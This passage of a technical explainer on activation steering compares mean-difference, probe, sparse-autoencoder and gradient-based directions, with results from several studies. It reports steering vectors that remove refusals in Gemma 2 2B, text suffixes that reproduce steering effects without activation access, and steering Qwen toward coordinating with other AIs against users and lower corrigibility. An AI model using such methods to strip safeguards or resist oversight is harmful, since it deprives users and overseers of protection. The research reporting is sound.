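The cosine between the mean difference and the discriminant is $5/(\sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{16.25})$, about 0.55. For bell-shaped classes, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.81 and the discriminant 0.94. The discriminant detects better because it relies on the second axis, where the gap between the classes is small but the noise is much smaller.

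In steering, adding the mean difference to (1, 0), the average hidden state without the concept, gives exactly (3, 1), the average with it. Adding a vector of the same length along the discriminant gives about (1.3, 2.2), where few real texts of either class have hidden states. This point is only 14% of the way to (3, 1) on the first axis, and on the second it is more than two standard deviations above the average for texts with the concept.

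Correlated noise makes the problem worse, since a probe can give weight to an axis unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept shifts only the first axis, by 1, and the noise on the two axes has variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The probe can then use the second axis to estimate the noise on the first, and the discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.9). Subtracting this noise helps detection, but steering along (1, −0.9) puts almost half of the push, measured by squared length, on an axis that the concept doesn't move. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the same divergence in simulated data, and calls the classifier's weights a "filter" and the direction in which the concept moves the hidden states a "pattern". Multiplying the filter by the covariance of all the hidden states recovers the pattern, as a multiple of the mean difference.

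Neither direction can have much effect when the model represents a concept without using it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés and represents the applicant's gender but doesn't base its decision on it.

The two-axis example also can't show which direction steers better in practice. If the later layers used only the second axis, the discriminant would steer better. In AxBench, the probe and the mean difference detected concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942, but the probe's steering score was 0.098, compared with 0.239 for the mean difference.

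### From the discriminant to the mean difference in small steps

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the directions in between as well. They used the family

$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu}{\lVert(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu\rVert},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ drowns out the covariance and gives the mean difference. A small one gives something close to the discriminant, though not the discriminant itself, because there were fewer texts than dimensions and $\Sigma_W$ therefore has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-dimensional example $\tau$ is 2.125, and at $\lambda=\tau$ the cosine with the mean difference has already risen from 0.55 to 0.90.

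The test used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each model. The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions with true answers and false answers that reflect common misconceptions. The sentiment data came from 2,000 Yelp reviews. Half of each dataset was used to compute the directions and half to test them. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most probable false answer. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

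A direction could look good in such a test merely by disturbing the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured each direction's side effect on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences at six strengths, and compared the directions at strengths that produced the same side effect. They matched the side effect to that of the mean difference at a modest strength, a divergence between 0.0013 and 0.0028, which is about a hundredth of the divergence in the earlier example with "mat". The conclusions therefore apply to weak steering, although the best steering direction stayed well towards the mean difference when the side effect was a quarter to four times that level.

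Detection was best near $\lambda=\tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98. With the mean difference as the direction, AUROCs fell to 0.60–0.89. Steering was strongest at much larger $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. "Different texts" means that the direction was computed from texts other than the prompts being steered, as in the main experiment. The intermediate direction is the one that steered best on one half of the test data, and its score comes from the other half.

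| Concept and model | Near the best probe ($\lambda=\tau$), different texts | Same, matched texts | Intermediate direction, different texts | Same, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
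| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference, and no direction between the two was clearly better than the mean difference. Sentiment looked like an exception at first, because the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference and an intermediate direction beat it by 27–56%.

Most of that exception came from the texts used to compute the directions. The sentiment directions came from up to 120 words of a review, while the steered prompts contained 24 words followed by the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. This matters because researchers commonly collect hidden states from one kind of text and steer another. The control also shortened the texts, however,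 so it doesn't isolate the effect of matching. Matching didn't always favor the mean difference either. For truthfulness in Gemma, where matching meant removing an instruction from the prompt, the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect and became less effective than even the $\lambda=\tau$ direction. In all six matched cases, the best region for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best region for detection was.

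A simple formula explains most of the pattern. Suppose only the part of the push that lies along $\Delta\mu$ changes the behavior. If $a_\lambda$ is the strength at which $w_\lambda$ reaches the permitted side effect, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of } w_\lambda}{\text{effect of } \Delta\mu} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w_\lambda,\Delta\mu).$$

At the probe end, the cosine is only 0.25–0.46. Those directions disturb neutral text less, so one can steer 1.3–1.5 times as strongly, but this doesn't make up for the lost alignment. A small move from the mean difference toward the probe can help, because it barely lowers the cosine and already allows stronger steering. The formula predicted where steering would peak in all six cases. It underestimated the sentiment gains in Llama and Qwen and the effects in Gemma generally, so something outside $\Delta\mu$ also contributes to steering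 in those cases.

A sweep over ten depths in each model found the same separation in 59 of 60 combinations. It also makes a poor case for choosing a layer by how well a probe works there. In Llama, the AUROC for truthfulness was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, almost the same, while the mean difference's steering effect fell from 0.455 to 0.011. For sentiment in Qwen the late layers were better, with an effect of 0.589 at layer 14 and 1.359 at layer 28. (Each layer had its own side-effect limit, so these effects are only roughly comparable.)

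The split was weaker for a third concept, whether the model can answer a trivia question. Sadeghi and Becker steered towards "unknown" on questions where the model gave a wrong answer that it rarely repeated when asked again. The mean difference raised the share of these questions that Llama declined to answer by 44 percentage points, and the best probe raised it by 32. The two directions had about equal effects in Qwen (around 30 points) and Gemma (around 18). On questions where the model kept repeating its wrong answer, the mean difference added only 2–5 points. The "unknown" texts were mostly questions that the models already declined to answer, so the direction probably represents declining more than ignorance, and changes answers that the model was already close to abandoning. Random directions with the same side effect also added 1–9 points on the questions with unstable answers.

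These results all concern gradual changes in log-probabilities and one kind of abstention, in three moderately sized models. Sadeghi and Becker also transferred both kinds of direction between the models, and probes generally kept more of their performance.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions before anyone has named a behavior. It is a small separate network trained to copy hidden states through a wide middle layer in which only a few numbers, called features, may be nonzero at once:

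$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero, and training minimizes the copying error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the number of active features. There may be over a hundred thousand features for a hidden state with a few thousand dimensions. Each feature has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, a list of $d$ numbers that one can add to the hidden state. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as baseball.

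An SAE separates detecting from steering, as the covariance formulas do. The encoder weights detect whether a feature is present, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that these weights are a filter, which may include more than the concept. People therefore steer with the decoder.

Choosing the feature is the hard part. Wu and colleagues started with features whose automatically written descriptions matched each concept. Steering with these features scored 0.165 in AxBench, compared with 0.239 for the mean difference. They then used the labeled training texts to pick the feature that detected each concept best, which raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score to 0.157. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports, across several tasks and methods, that choosing the features with the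 highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen think AxBench's results understate how well SAEs can steer. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched SAE features to the posts' tags. They also dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the output, though this step made little difference. On several of the sites, the selected features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but prompting still did better. The improvement is real, but the test was easier than AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the concepts were ones that the SAE represents well, and prompting also scored higher on these simpler labels than it had in AxBench. They took the mean difference's score from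 AxBench and didn't rerun that method on the new concepts.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, did run both methods on the same tasks, again with Gemma 2 models. For each task Xie looked for features that were strongly active with an instruction or worked examples in the prompt but not without them, and steered with one feature at a time. The results go both ways:

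| Task | Mean difference | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON, 9B chat model | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| Answer in lowercase, 9B chat model | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Answer in capitals, 9B chat model | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K math problems, 2B model | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| GSM8K math problems, 9B model | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| SVAMP math problems, 9B model | 56.0% | 70.8% |

On the last task the unsteered model scored 64.7%, so steering with the mean difference lowered the score. Xie also tried to make the model include a particular word but found no usable feature, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction.

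The math gains are less impressive than they look. Steering the smaller model with the best feature worked about as well as starting its answer with the word "Since", which scored 18.4% on GSM8K. In the larger model, the mean difference made answers begin with "First", and simply supplying that word scored 58.2%. Xie weakened the feature's push as the answer went on, because at constant strength the smaller model could end up writing "Since Since Since". (The math scores count a correct number anywhere in the answer, which is generous.)

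The descriptions of the SAE features were little help here, even though SAEs are supposed to be easier to interpret. The two features that produced lowercase had descriptions about audio and punctuation, and the one that produced capitals had a description about rules in user agreements, so someone choosing by description would have passed over all three.

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) combines the methods. It computes the mean difference between the feature values of two groups of texts, keeps the few features that increase most, and builds the direction from their decoder vectors. Keeping every feature and weighting each by its difference would give the ordinary mean difference again, apart from the SAE's copying error. The method therefore filters the mean difference, removing whatever the discarded features represent. This should help with accidental differences such as length, if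 length has its own features and they aren't among the few kept.

### Which method suits which case

For steering, the mean difference is the sensible default. Its only settings are the layer, the token and the strength, and it outperformed principal components and probes in quite different setups. With enough held-out data, one can also try values of $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $100\tau$. The texts used to choose $\lambda$ should be different from those used for the final score, since the best of a dozen directions will usually appear to give a gain even if there is no real one.

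The mean difference and the discriminant are both computed from $\Delta\mu$, so both directions are zero when two groups of texts have the same average hidden state and differ only in how widely their hidden states scatter. Pham and colleagues address this by first passing hidden states through a random nonlinear expansion, which can turn a difference in scatter into a difference in averages. They then steer in the expanded space and map the result back.

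A discriminant or trained probe makes sense for detection, such as deciding whether a prompt needs steering. If only a probe is available, multiplying it by the covariance of the hidden states takes little compute and gives a direction better suited to steering.

Principal components have a narrower use, when nobody knows which text in each pair shows the behavior. The midpoint version still works in this case because replacing $d_i$ with $-d_i$ leaves it unchanged. A few labeled examples are then enough to determine the direction's sign.

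An SAE is most useful when there are no labeled texts, or when the aim is to find out what a direction contains. But someone must already have trained an SAE for the right model and layer, and it may have no feature for the behavior in question. If there are labeled texts, computing the mean difference too takes very little extra effort, so both can be tried.

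## Computing a direction from gradients

Backpropagating a loss on the model's answer through the later layers shows which change in the hidden state would lower that loss. Unlike a mean difference, this gradient depends on how those layers respond to the change.

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Run the model on an example and compute a loss, such as the negative log-probability of the desired answer.
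2. Compute the activation gradient at the chosen layer, with the same backward pass that training uses.
3. Do this for all $N$ examples and average the gradients.
4. Reverse the sign, because a gradient points towards higher loss.

If $g_i$ is the activation gradient on example $i$, the direction is

$$v = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i .$$

If steering adds $v$ at every token, $g_i$ is the sum of the gradients at all the tokens of that example. This method needs more memory than computing a mean difference, because the backward pass uses intermediate results from every layer above the chosen one.

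### An example with two answers

Suppose the hidden state $h$ has only two entries and the model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. Let $u$ be the difference between the two answers' rows in the output matrix, so that $u\cdot h$ is the right answer's lead in score. Softmax then gives the right answer the probability $p=\sigma(u\cdot h)$, where $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loss and its gradient are

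$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(u\cdot h), \qquad g = -(1-p)\,u .$$

With $h=(1,0)$ and $u=(0.6,0.8)$, the lead is 0.6 and $p$ is 0.65. The gradient is about (−0.21, −0.28). A step of size 2 against it moves the hidden state to about (1.43, 0.57) and raises the right answer's probability to 0.79. The loss falls from 0.44 to 0.24. The first-order formula predicts 0.19, so even in this example a step of this length reduces the loss slightly less than predicted.

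More than half of the push is along the second axis, where $h$ was zero. If real texts differ only along the first axis, their mean difference has no component along the second, even though the output depends more on the second. The gradient does have a component along the second axis, but following it moves the hidden state to a point that real texts may never produce.

At $h=(3,0)$ the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.86, and the gradient shrinks to about (−0.09, −0.11), 40% of its earlier length. At $h=(10,0)$ the gradient is almost zero. A mean difference would weight these three examples equally, whereas an average gradient comes mostly from examples the model gets wrong, which are the ones steering should fix.

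The same weighting makes the method sensitive to bad labels. If someone marks the wrong answer as right at $h=(3,0)$, the factor in front of $u$ flips sign and grows in size from 0.14 to 0.86. That one example cancels six correctly labeled ones at the same point.

The factor $1-p$ comes from the loss, so differentiating a different quantity can remove it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses scenarios about shutdown and differentiates the score of the answer KEEP minus the score of the answer STOP. In the two-entry example, the gradient of this difference is $u$ at every hidden state, however confident the model is. The method averages the gradients over its training scenarios, scales the result to length one and reuses this direction throughout the evaluation.

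A gradient has to be scaled before it is used for steering because its length depends on the loss and on how confident the model was. Researchers have to find the right strength by trial. A mean difference already has a meaningful length, since adding it at strength 1 moves the average of one group to the average of the other.

### The score has to pass through the output

One can also differentiate a probe's score to try to move the model towards whatever the probe detects. For a linear probe with score $w\cdot h + b$, the gradient is $w$ at every hidden state. This gradient contains no information about the later layers, so it has the same weakness as any other probe direction.

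In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to improve a model's answers to logic problems by steering along directions derived from probes, but every attempt failed. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. A probe could still predict whether an answer would be right. Trained on the hidden states of the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, it reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens.

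A likely reason is that the probe picks up something that accompanies right answers without causing them. On a second set of questions, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs of answers to the same question, but this success came almost entirely from pairs in which the wrong answer came sooner. Raising the score might therefore change how hurried the reasoning looks without changing its quality. Kirin limits the negative result to the methods, strengths and sample sizes tried, so stronger steering could still have had some effect.

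The score can be anything that depends on what the model does, not just the probability of a text. In *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), a small network has learned to reach a goal in a grid by either of two routes. One gradient update on a fixed batch of its runs gives offsets for two hidden layers that should make the network prefer one route. A mean difference for the same task compares the activations from successful runs on each route and has to leave out failed runs.

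### How far one step can go

Adding the next term to the first-order approximation shows when a step of size $\eta$ goes too far:

$$\text{loss}(h-\eta g) \approx \text{loss}(h) - \eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g .$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. If $g^\top H g$ is positive, the step lowers the loss only if $\eta$ is below $2\lVert g\rVert^2/(g^\top H g)$. This limit can be very small when the loss curves sharply along $g$.

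In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated this curvature in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their loss was the negative log-probability of a single first token that signals the desired behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Across four behaviors and three layers per model, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. A step size that is safe in one direction can therefore be far too large in another.

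They then steered with only the part of each mean difference that lay along the 15 sharpest directions. In all 36 combinations of model, behavior and layer, the undesired token ended up more probable than the desired one on 53–100% of inputs, though some of these inputs may have favored the undesired token before steering. The sharp part made up only 1–5% of a typical mean difference's squared length. Removing it improved open-ended text in all 25 tests.

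These tests used mean differences, but the problem may be worse for gradients. The sharpest directions are mostly those that the later layers amplify most. Computing a gradient passes backwards through the same layers, so a gradient will probably contain more of these sharp directions than a mean difference does. Azizi and colleagues subtract the sharp part, which works on any steering direction and takes about 40 seconds of computation per layer.

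### COLD-Steer's imagined training step

Sharma and Trivedi (2026) arrive at activation gradients differently in *COLD-Steer*. They ask how the hidden state for a new prompt would change if the model were trained very slightly on the examples. Adding that change directly to the hidden state should have much the same effect as the training.

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $G$ the sum of the loss gradients with respect to those weights over all the examples. One ordinary training step would change the weights by $-\frac{\eta}{N}G$. The effect on the hidden state $h(x)$ of a new prompt $x$ depends on the matrix $J(x)$, which holds the derivative of every entry of $h(x)$ with respect to every weight:

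$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\,J(x)\,G .$$

The chain rule splits each example's weight gradient into two parts, $J(x_i)^\top g_i$. The activation gradient $g_i$ shows how the hidden state should change, and $J(x_i)^\top$ translates this into changes to the weights. Substituting gives

$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K(x,x_i)\,g_i, \qquad K(x,x_i)=J(x)\,J(x_i)^\top .$$

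The $d\times d$ matrix $K$, called the neural tangent kernel, describes how training on example $i$ affects the model on prompt $x$. The effect is strong if the two texts use the model's weights in similar ways. Computing $K$ would require another backward pass for each new prompt, which Sharma and Trivedi consider too computationally demanding.

Their first shortcut, the unit kernel, replaces $K$ with the number 1:

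$$\Delta h = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i .$$

This is again the average negative activation gradient. It no longer depends on the new prompt, so it is a single vector that one can save and reuse.

Sharma and Trivedi justify the shortcut by arguing that examples of one behavior should produce similar weight gradients. That would make $K$ similar for all the examples, but it wouldn't make $K$ equal to 1, and a constant matrix can still change the direction of the average gradient. The shortcut would be nearly right if training changed only the last matrix of the layer, because $K$ would then be a single number for each pair of texts, the dot product of that matrix's inputs on the two texts. When training also changes earlier weights, $K$ mixes the entries of the gradient.

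The second version avoids this approximation by running the new prompt twice, once with the original weights and once with weights moved a tiny distance along $G$:

$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon N}\big[h(x;\,\theta+\varepsilon G)-h(x;\,\theta)\big], \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-6}.$$

This is a finite difference, the change in the hidden state divided by the size of the nudge. Each new prompt needs two forward passes, no matter how many examples there are.

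The finite-difference version therefore gives a shift that depends on the prompt, not a single reusable vector. Computing the shift requires $G$, which had 3.14 billion entries in a test on Llama 2 7B, compared with 4,096 for a steering direction in that model. Sharma and Trivedi tried to save memory by dropping the smallest changes. Keeping 2.12 billion entries reduced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.68, the model's score on that task without steering, and keeping 5.28 million reduced it to 0.64. Averaging the shifts over many prompts would give a fixed vector, but it would remove the dependence on the prompt that distinguishes the method from the unit kernel.

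A training step can also change a model in ways that no added vector can. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) explains this with a single layer, which turns its input $h$ into $h+F(h)$. Fine-tuning the layer changes only $F(h)$, whereas steering after the layer acts on the whole sum. Training the weights and the steering together outperformed training either one alone.

### Is the mean difference a special case?

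Sharma and Trivedi state that their unit-kernel formula becomes the mean difference if the loss on a contrast pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\lVert h_+ - h_-\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient gives the mean difference, up to a constant factor, only if we treat $h_-$ as fixed. The negative gradient with respect to $h_+$ is $2(h_+-h_-)$, and averaging it over pairs gives twice the mean difference. The negative gradient with respect to $h_-$ is the opposite, so adding the two would give zero.

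The loss is odd because it decreases without limit as the two hidden states move apart, and it doesn't involve the model's output. A more natural choice is the squared distance between the states, without the minus sign, differentiated with respect to $h_-$ while $h_+$ stays fixed. Lowering this loss moves the undesired state towards the desired one, again along $h_+-h_-$. Neither version shows that the mean difference follows a training signal about behavior, because any vector $v$ is the negative gradient of some loss, for instance $-v\cdot h$.

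### What COLD-Steer achieved with 50 examples

Sharma and Trivedi tested both versions on the seven behaviors from Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice data. They trained on contrast pairs with a preference loss, which falls as the desired answer becomes more probable relative to the undesired one. They used the ordinary language-model loss for desired answers alone. They counted an answer as correct if the option showing the behavior scored higher than the other option. The table gives averages over the seven behaviors, with 50 examples for each.

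| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55% | 62% | 49% |
| Mean difference | 53% | 72% | 53% |
| Trained vector, pairs | 54% | 69% | 57% |
| Unit kernel, pairs | 55% | 63% | 49% |
| Unit kernel, desired answers only | 70% | 68% | 50% |
| Finite difference, pairs | 61% | 84% | 93% |
| Finite difference, desired answers only | 59% | 79% | 84% |

The finite-difference version clearly performed best in the two chat models. The unit kernel, the only one of the two versions that yields a reusable vector, had almost no effect with pairs. With desired answers alone, it had the highest score in the base Llama model, where it raised three of the behaviors to about 90%. Its failure in Qwen may be due to weak steering, since the search covered strengths only up to 2.

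The trained vector was a weak baseline. It was trained for only two passes over the 50 examples in batches of eight, or about 14 updates, so the table gives little evidence of how well a properly trained vector can perform.

The unit kernel did best in a different test, in which the model had to match the answers that groups of Americans gave to opinion surveys. With ten examples, it reduced the KL divergence between the model's answers and those of Black respondents from 2.43 to 0.86. A trained vector reduced it to 1.67 and the finite-difference version to 2.14. Sharma and Trivedi suspect that the finite-difference version did poorly because this loss changes too abruptly for their fixed $\varepsilon$, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ didn't help.

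When asked multiple-choice questions about coordinating with other AI systems against its users' interests, Qwen chose the coordinating answer 2% of the time without steering and 98% with the finite-difference version. A preference for one letter can't explain this change. Several methods seem to have made the base Llama model pick the same letter every time, which gave scores of only 36% to 72%, so Qwen's choice must have depended on what the options meant.

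However, the test records only which option is ahead, not by how much. Qwen scored 2% without steering, so it already told the two options apart almost perfectly, and reversing its preference on every question is enough to reach 98%. Steering could simply make Qwen choose the option it would normally reject, without changing how it approaches other AI systems.

Open-ended answers are a better check. Sharma and Trivedi had the language model GPT-5-mini grade them from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behavior:

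| Behavior in Qwen 2.5 7B | Two-choice accuracy | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 2% → 98% | 0.34 → 0.16 |
| Corrigibility | 38% → 98% | 6.54 → 2.28 |
| Hallucination | 32% → 94% | 0.78 → 9.98 |
| Preferring quick rewards | 56% → 94% | 1.38 → 2.34 |
| Refusal | 90% → 94% | 3.86 → 4.90 |
| Survival instinct | 38% → 76% | 7.48 → 5.76 |
| Sycophancy | 90% → 94% | 0.72 → 0.83 |

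Three of the seven behaviors moved the wrong way in free text, including the one that had jumped from 2% to 98%. In the Llama chat model, all seven scores rose, but the average went only from 2.9 to 3.5. Mistral 7B's average rose more, from 3.2 to 5.9, and its refusal score rose from 1.1 to 7.5.

Sharma and Trivedi attribute the low scores to a mismatch, because the examples were multiple-choice questions and the test required prose answers. They also steered only the prompt, which avoids compounding errors but may let the effect fade. Some steered answers are strange. When asked whether everyone would be better off if it could run forever, the Llama chat model began with "Indians are a symbol of hope". Qwen's hallucination score of 9.98 may partly reflect similarly garbled answers, which a grader could well count as invented content.

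### Using gradients to choose tokens

The method of Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, uses gradients for a smaller job. They identify the words in a prompt that push the model towards the preferred or the dispreferred answer, and a comparison of activations then supplies the direction. For a prompt $x$ the score is

$$f(x) = \log P(\text{preferred answer}\mid x) - \log P(\text{dispreferred answer}\mid x).$$

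An ordinary gradient can miss an important word when the model is already confident, as happened at $h=(10,0)$. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral input $\tilde x$, such as a masked text, to the real one. The credit for token $j$ is

$$a_j = (x_j-\tilde x_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde x + t(x-\tilde x)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt ,$$

where $x_j$ is the token's embedding. The credits of all the tokens sum to $f(x)-f(\tilde x)$, so confidence at the end of the path can't make them all vanish.

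The two-answer example shows the difference when $h$ is the input and the probability $p$ is the score. At $h=(10,0)$, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the first entry a credit of only 0.015. Integrating from (0,0) gives it 0.50, the full rise in probability from 0.50 to almost 1. The score $f$ in *GrAInS* avoids this kind of saturation because in the same example it would equal $u\cdot h$, whose gradient is constant. With this score, integration helps only with saturation inside the network.

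The remaining steps resemble the methods based on activations:

1. Find the three tokens with the most positive credit and the three with the most negative.
2. Mask the positive tokens, run the model again and subtract the new hidden state at the last token from the original one. Do the same for the negative tokens.
3. Over 50 examples, take the first principal component of the positive differences, $v^+$, and of the negative differences, $v^-$.
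4. Use $v = v^+ - v^-$ at each layer.

The difference for the positive tokens captures what they contribute to the hidden state, so adding $v^+$ should strengthen their influence, while subtracting $v^-$ weakens the influence of the harmful tokens. A program has to fix the signs of both components before subtracting. The first component explained 70–90% of the variance across datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the directions on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text. The table shows the average score on these three tests and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Steering should leave the MMLU score unchanged. ICV is an older method that uses a principal component of activation differences instead of gradients.

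| Method | Three tests, Llama 3.1 8B | Three tests, Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU, Llama | MMLU, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.1% | 55.4% | 69.3% | 74.6% |
| Mean difference | 57.6% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 62.9% |
| ICV | 55.8% | 58.8% | 69.2% | 74.4% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56.5% | 60.6% | 67.7% | 72.2% |
| GrAInS | 59.8% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 74.3% |

GrAInS made its largest gain in Llama's truthfulness, which rose from 34.2% to 47.4%, while the mean difference raised it to 44.6%. On average, GrAInS beat the mean difference by only two to three points. Its advantage on MMLU was much larger, but gradients probably aren't the reason, since ICV preserves MMLU scores just as well and, like GrAInS, rescales each steered hidden state to its original length.

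Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to models that take images as input, where the selected tokens can represent parts of an image. In LLaVA 1.6 7B, the method reduced the rate of hallucinated answers from 0.624 to 0.514, while steering with the mean difference reduced it to 0.610.

### From one step to many

A trained vector starts from the same gradient and keeps going. Let the loss of a vector be its average over the examples,

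$$L(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{loss}_i(h_i+v).$$

The first step of gradient descent from $v=0$ gives the average negative activation gradient. The next step computes new gradients with this vector added, and training repeats this until the loss stops improving. In the two-answer example, a second step of size 2 would raise the probability from 0.79 to 0.85. The direction stays $u$ in that example and only the length grows, but in a real model the direction also changes.

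A workable definition of "no further training" is that nothing is updated repeatedly. The average gradient, the unit kernel and GrAInS qualify, although all three need access to gradients. The finite-difference version also qualifies, since it changes the weights slightly for one forward pass and then discards the change. A vector found by repeated optimization doesn't qualify, even if the model's weights stay frozen and the optimization needs only one example.

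The extra steps can make a large difference. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors on the *AxBench* concepts, using 72 training pairs for each concept. Averaged over the four test sets for Gemma 2, vectors trained only to make the desired replies more probable scored 0.65, compared with 0.24 for the mean difference and 0.89 for prompting. The training also involved a search over settings, with 72 runs for each combination of method and loss.

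The choice of loss matters too. An earlier method, BiPO, trains a vector to prefer the desired reply at positive strength and the ordinary reply at negative strength. It measures both preferences relative to the unsteered model:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_v(\text{desired})}{p(\text{desired})} - \log\frac{p_v(\text{ordinary})}{p(\text{ordinary})}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma(\alpha\beta\Delta).$$

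Here $p_v$ is the steered model's probability and $p$ is the original model's. Training draws the strength $\alpha$ at random between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. BiPO scored only 0.19. Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the comparison with the original model, which keeps the steered model close to its usual behavior. A task such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming requires very unusual replies.

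Their own method, RePS, drops that comparison and gives extra weight to desired replies that are unlikely under the original model. When the strength is negative, it removes the part of the hidden state along $v$ and trains the model to prefer the ordinary reply. RePS scored 0.72, and in one of the four tests it beat prompting, 0.756 to 0.698. Its advantage over the simpler loss nearly disappeared in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where RePS scored 1.230, the simpler loss 1.219, and prompting 1.486.

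A vector can be trained on a single prompt by raising the probability of a chosen answer, lowering the probability of the usual answer, or both. In an early case, Subramani and colleagues trained vectors that each made a model reproduce one sentence. Whether such a vector also changes the answers to other prompts depends heavily on the prompt chosen for training.

When 24 vectors were each trained on a single prompt to stop Gemma 2 2B from refusing requests, the best one led the model to give harmful answers to 96.9% of the requests in a standard test, but only two others exceeded 70%. Vectors trained on different prompts also had very low cosine similarity, even when they served the same purpose. An optimizer can find many different vectors that lower the same loss, so low similarity is weaker evidence of noise here than it would be for mean differences. A trained vector should therefore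 be tested on other prompts before anyone trusts or discards it.

Input optimization changes the text instead of the activations. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) starts with a vector that makes a model answer in German, computed as the mean difference between activations on German and English texts. Akar then searches for a suffix, a string of tokens after the prompt, that produces the activations the vector would have produced. Each step of the search uses gradients to find promising replacement tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The loss is the squared distance from the target activations, summed over several token positions and four layers.

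The suffixes reproduced the German vector's effect almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. Finding a suffix requires many rounds of optimization and full access to a model, but using it requires only the ability to enter text. Akar's search starts from a direction that one of the other methods must first compute. The resulting suffix can then produce that direction's effect in models whose activations users can't access.

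## Applying the direction during decoding

Applying a direction during decoding requires choosing a layer, the tokens at which to apply it, an operation that combines it with the hidden state, and a strength. A poor choice for any of these can make a good direction appear ineffective.

### Layer

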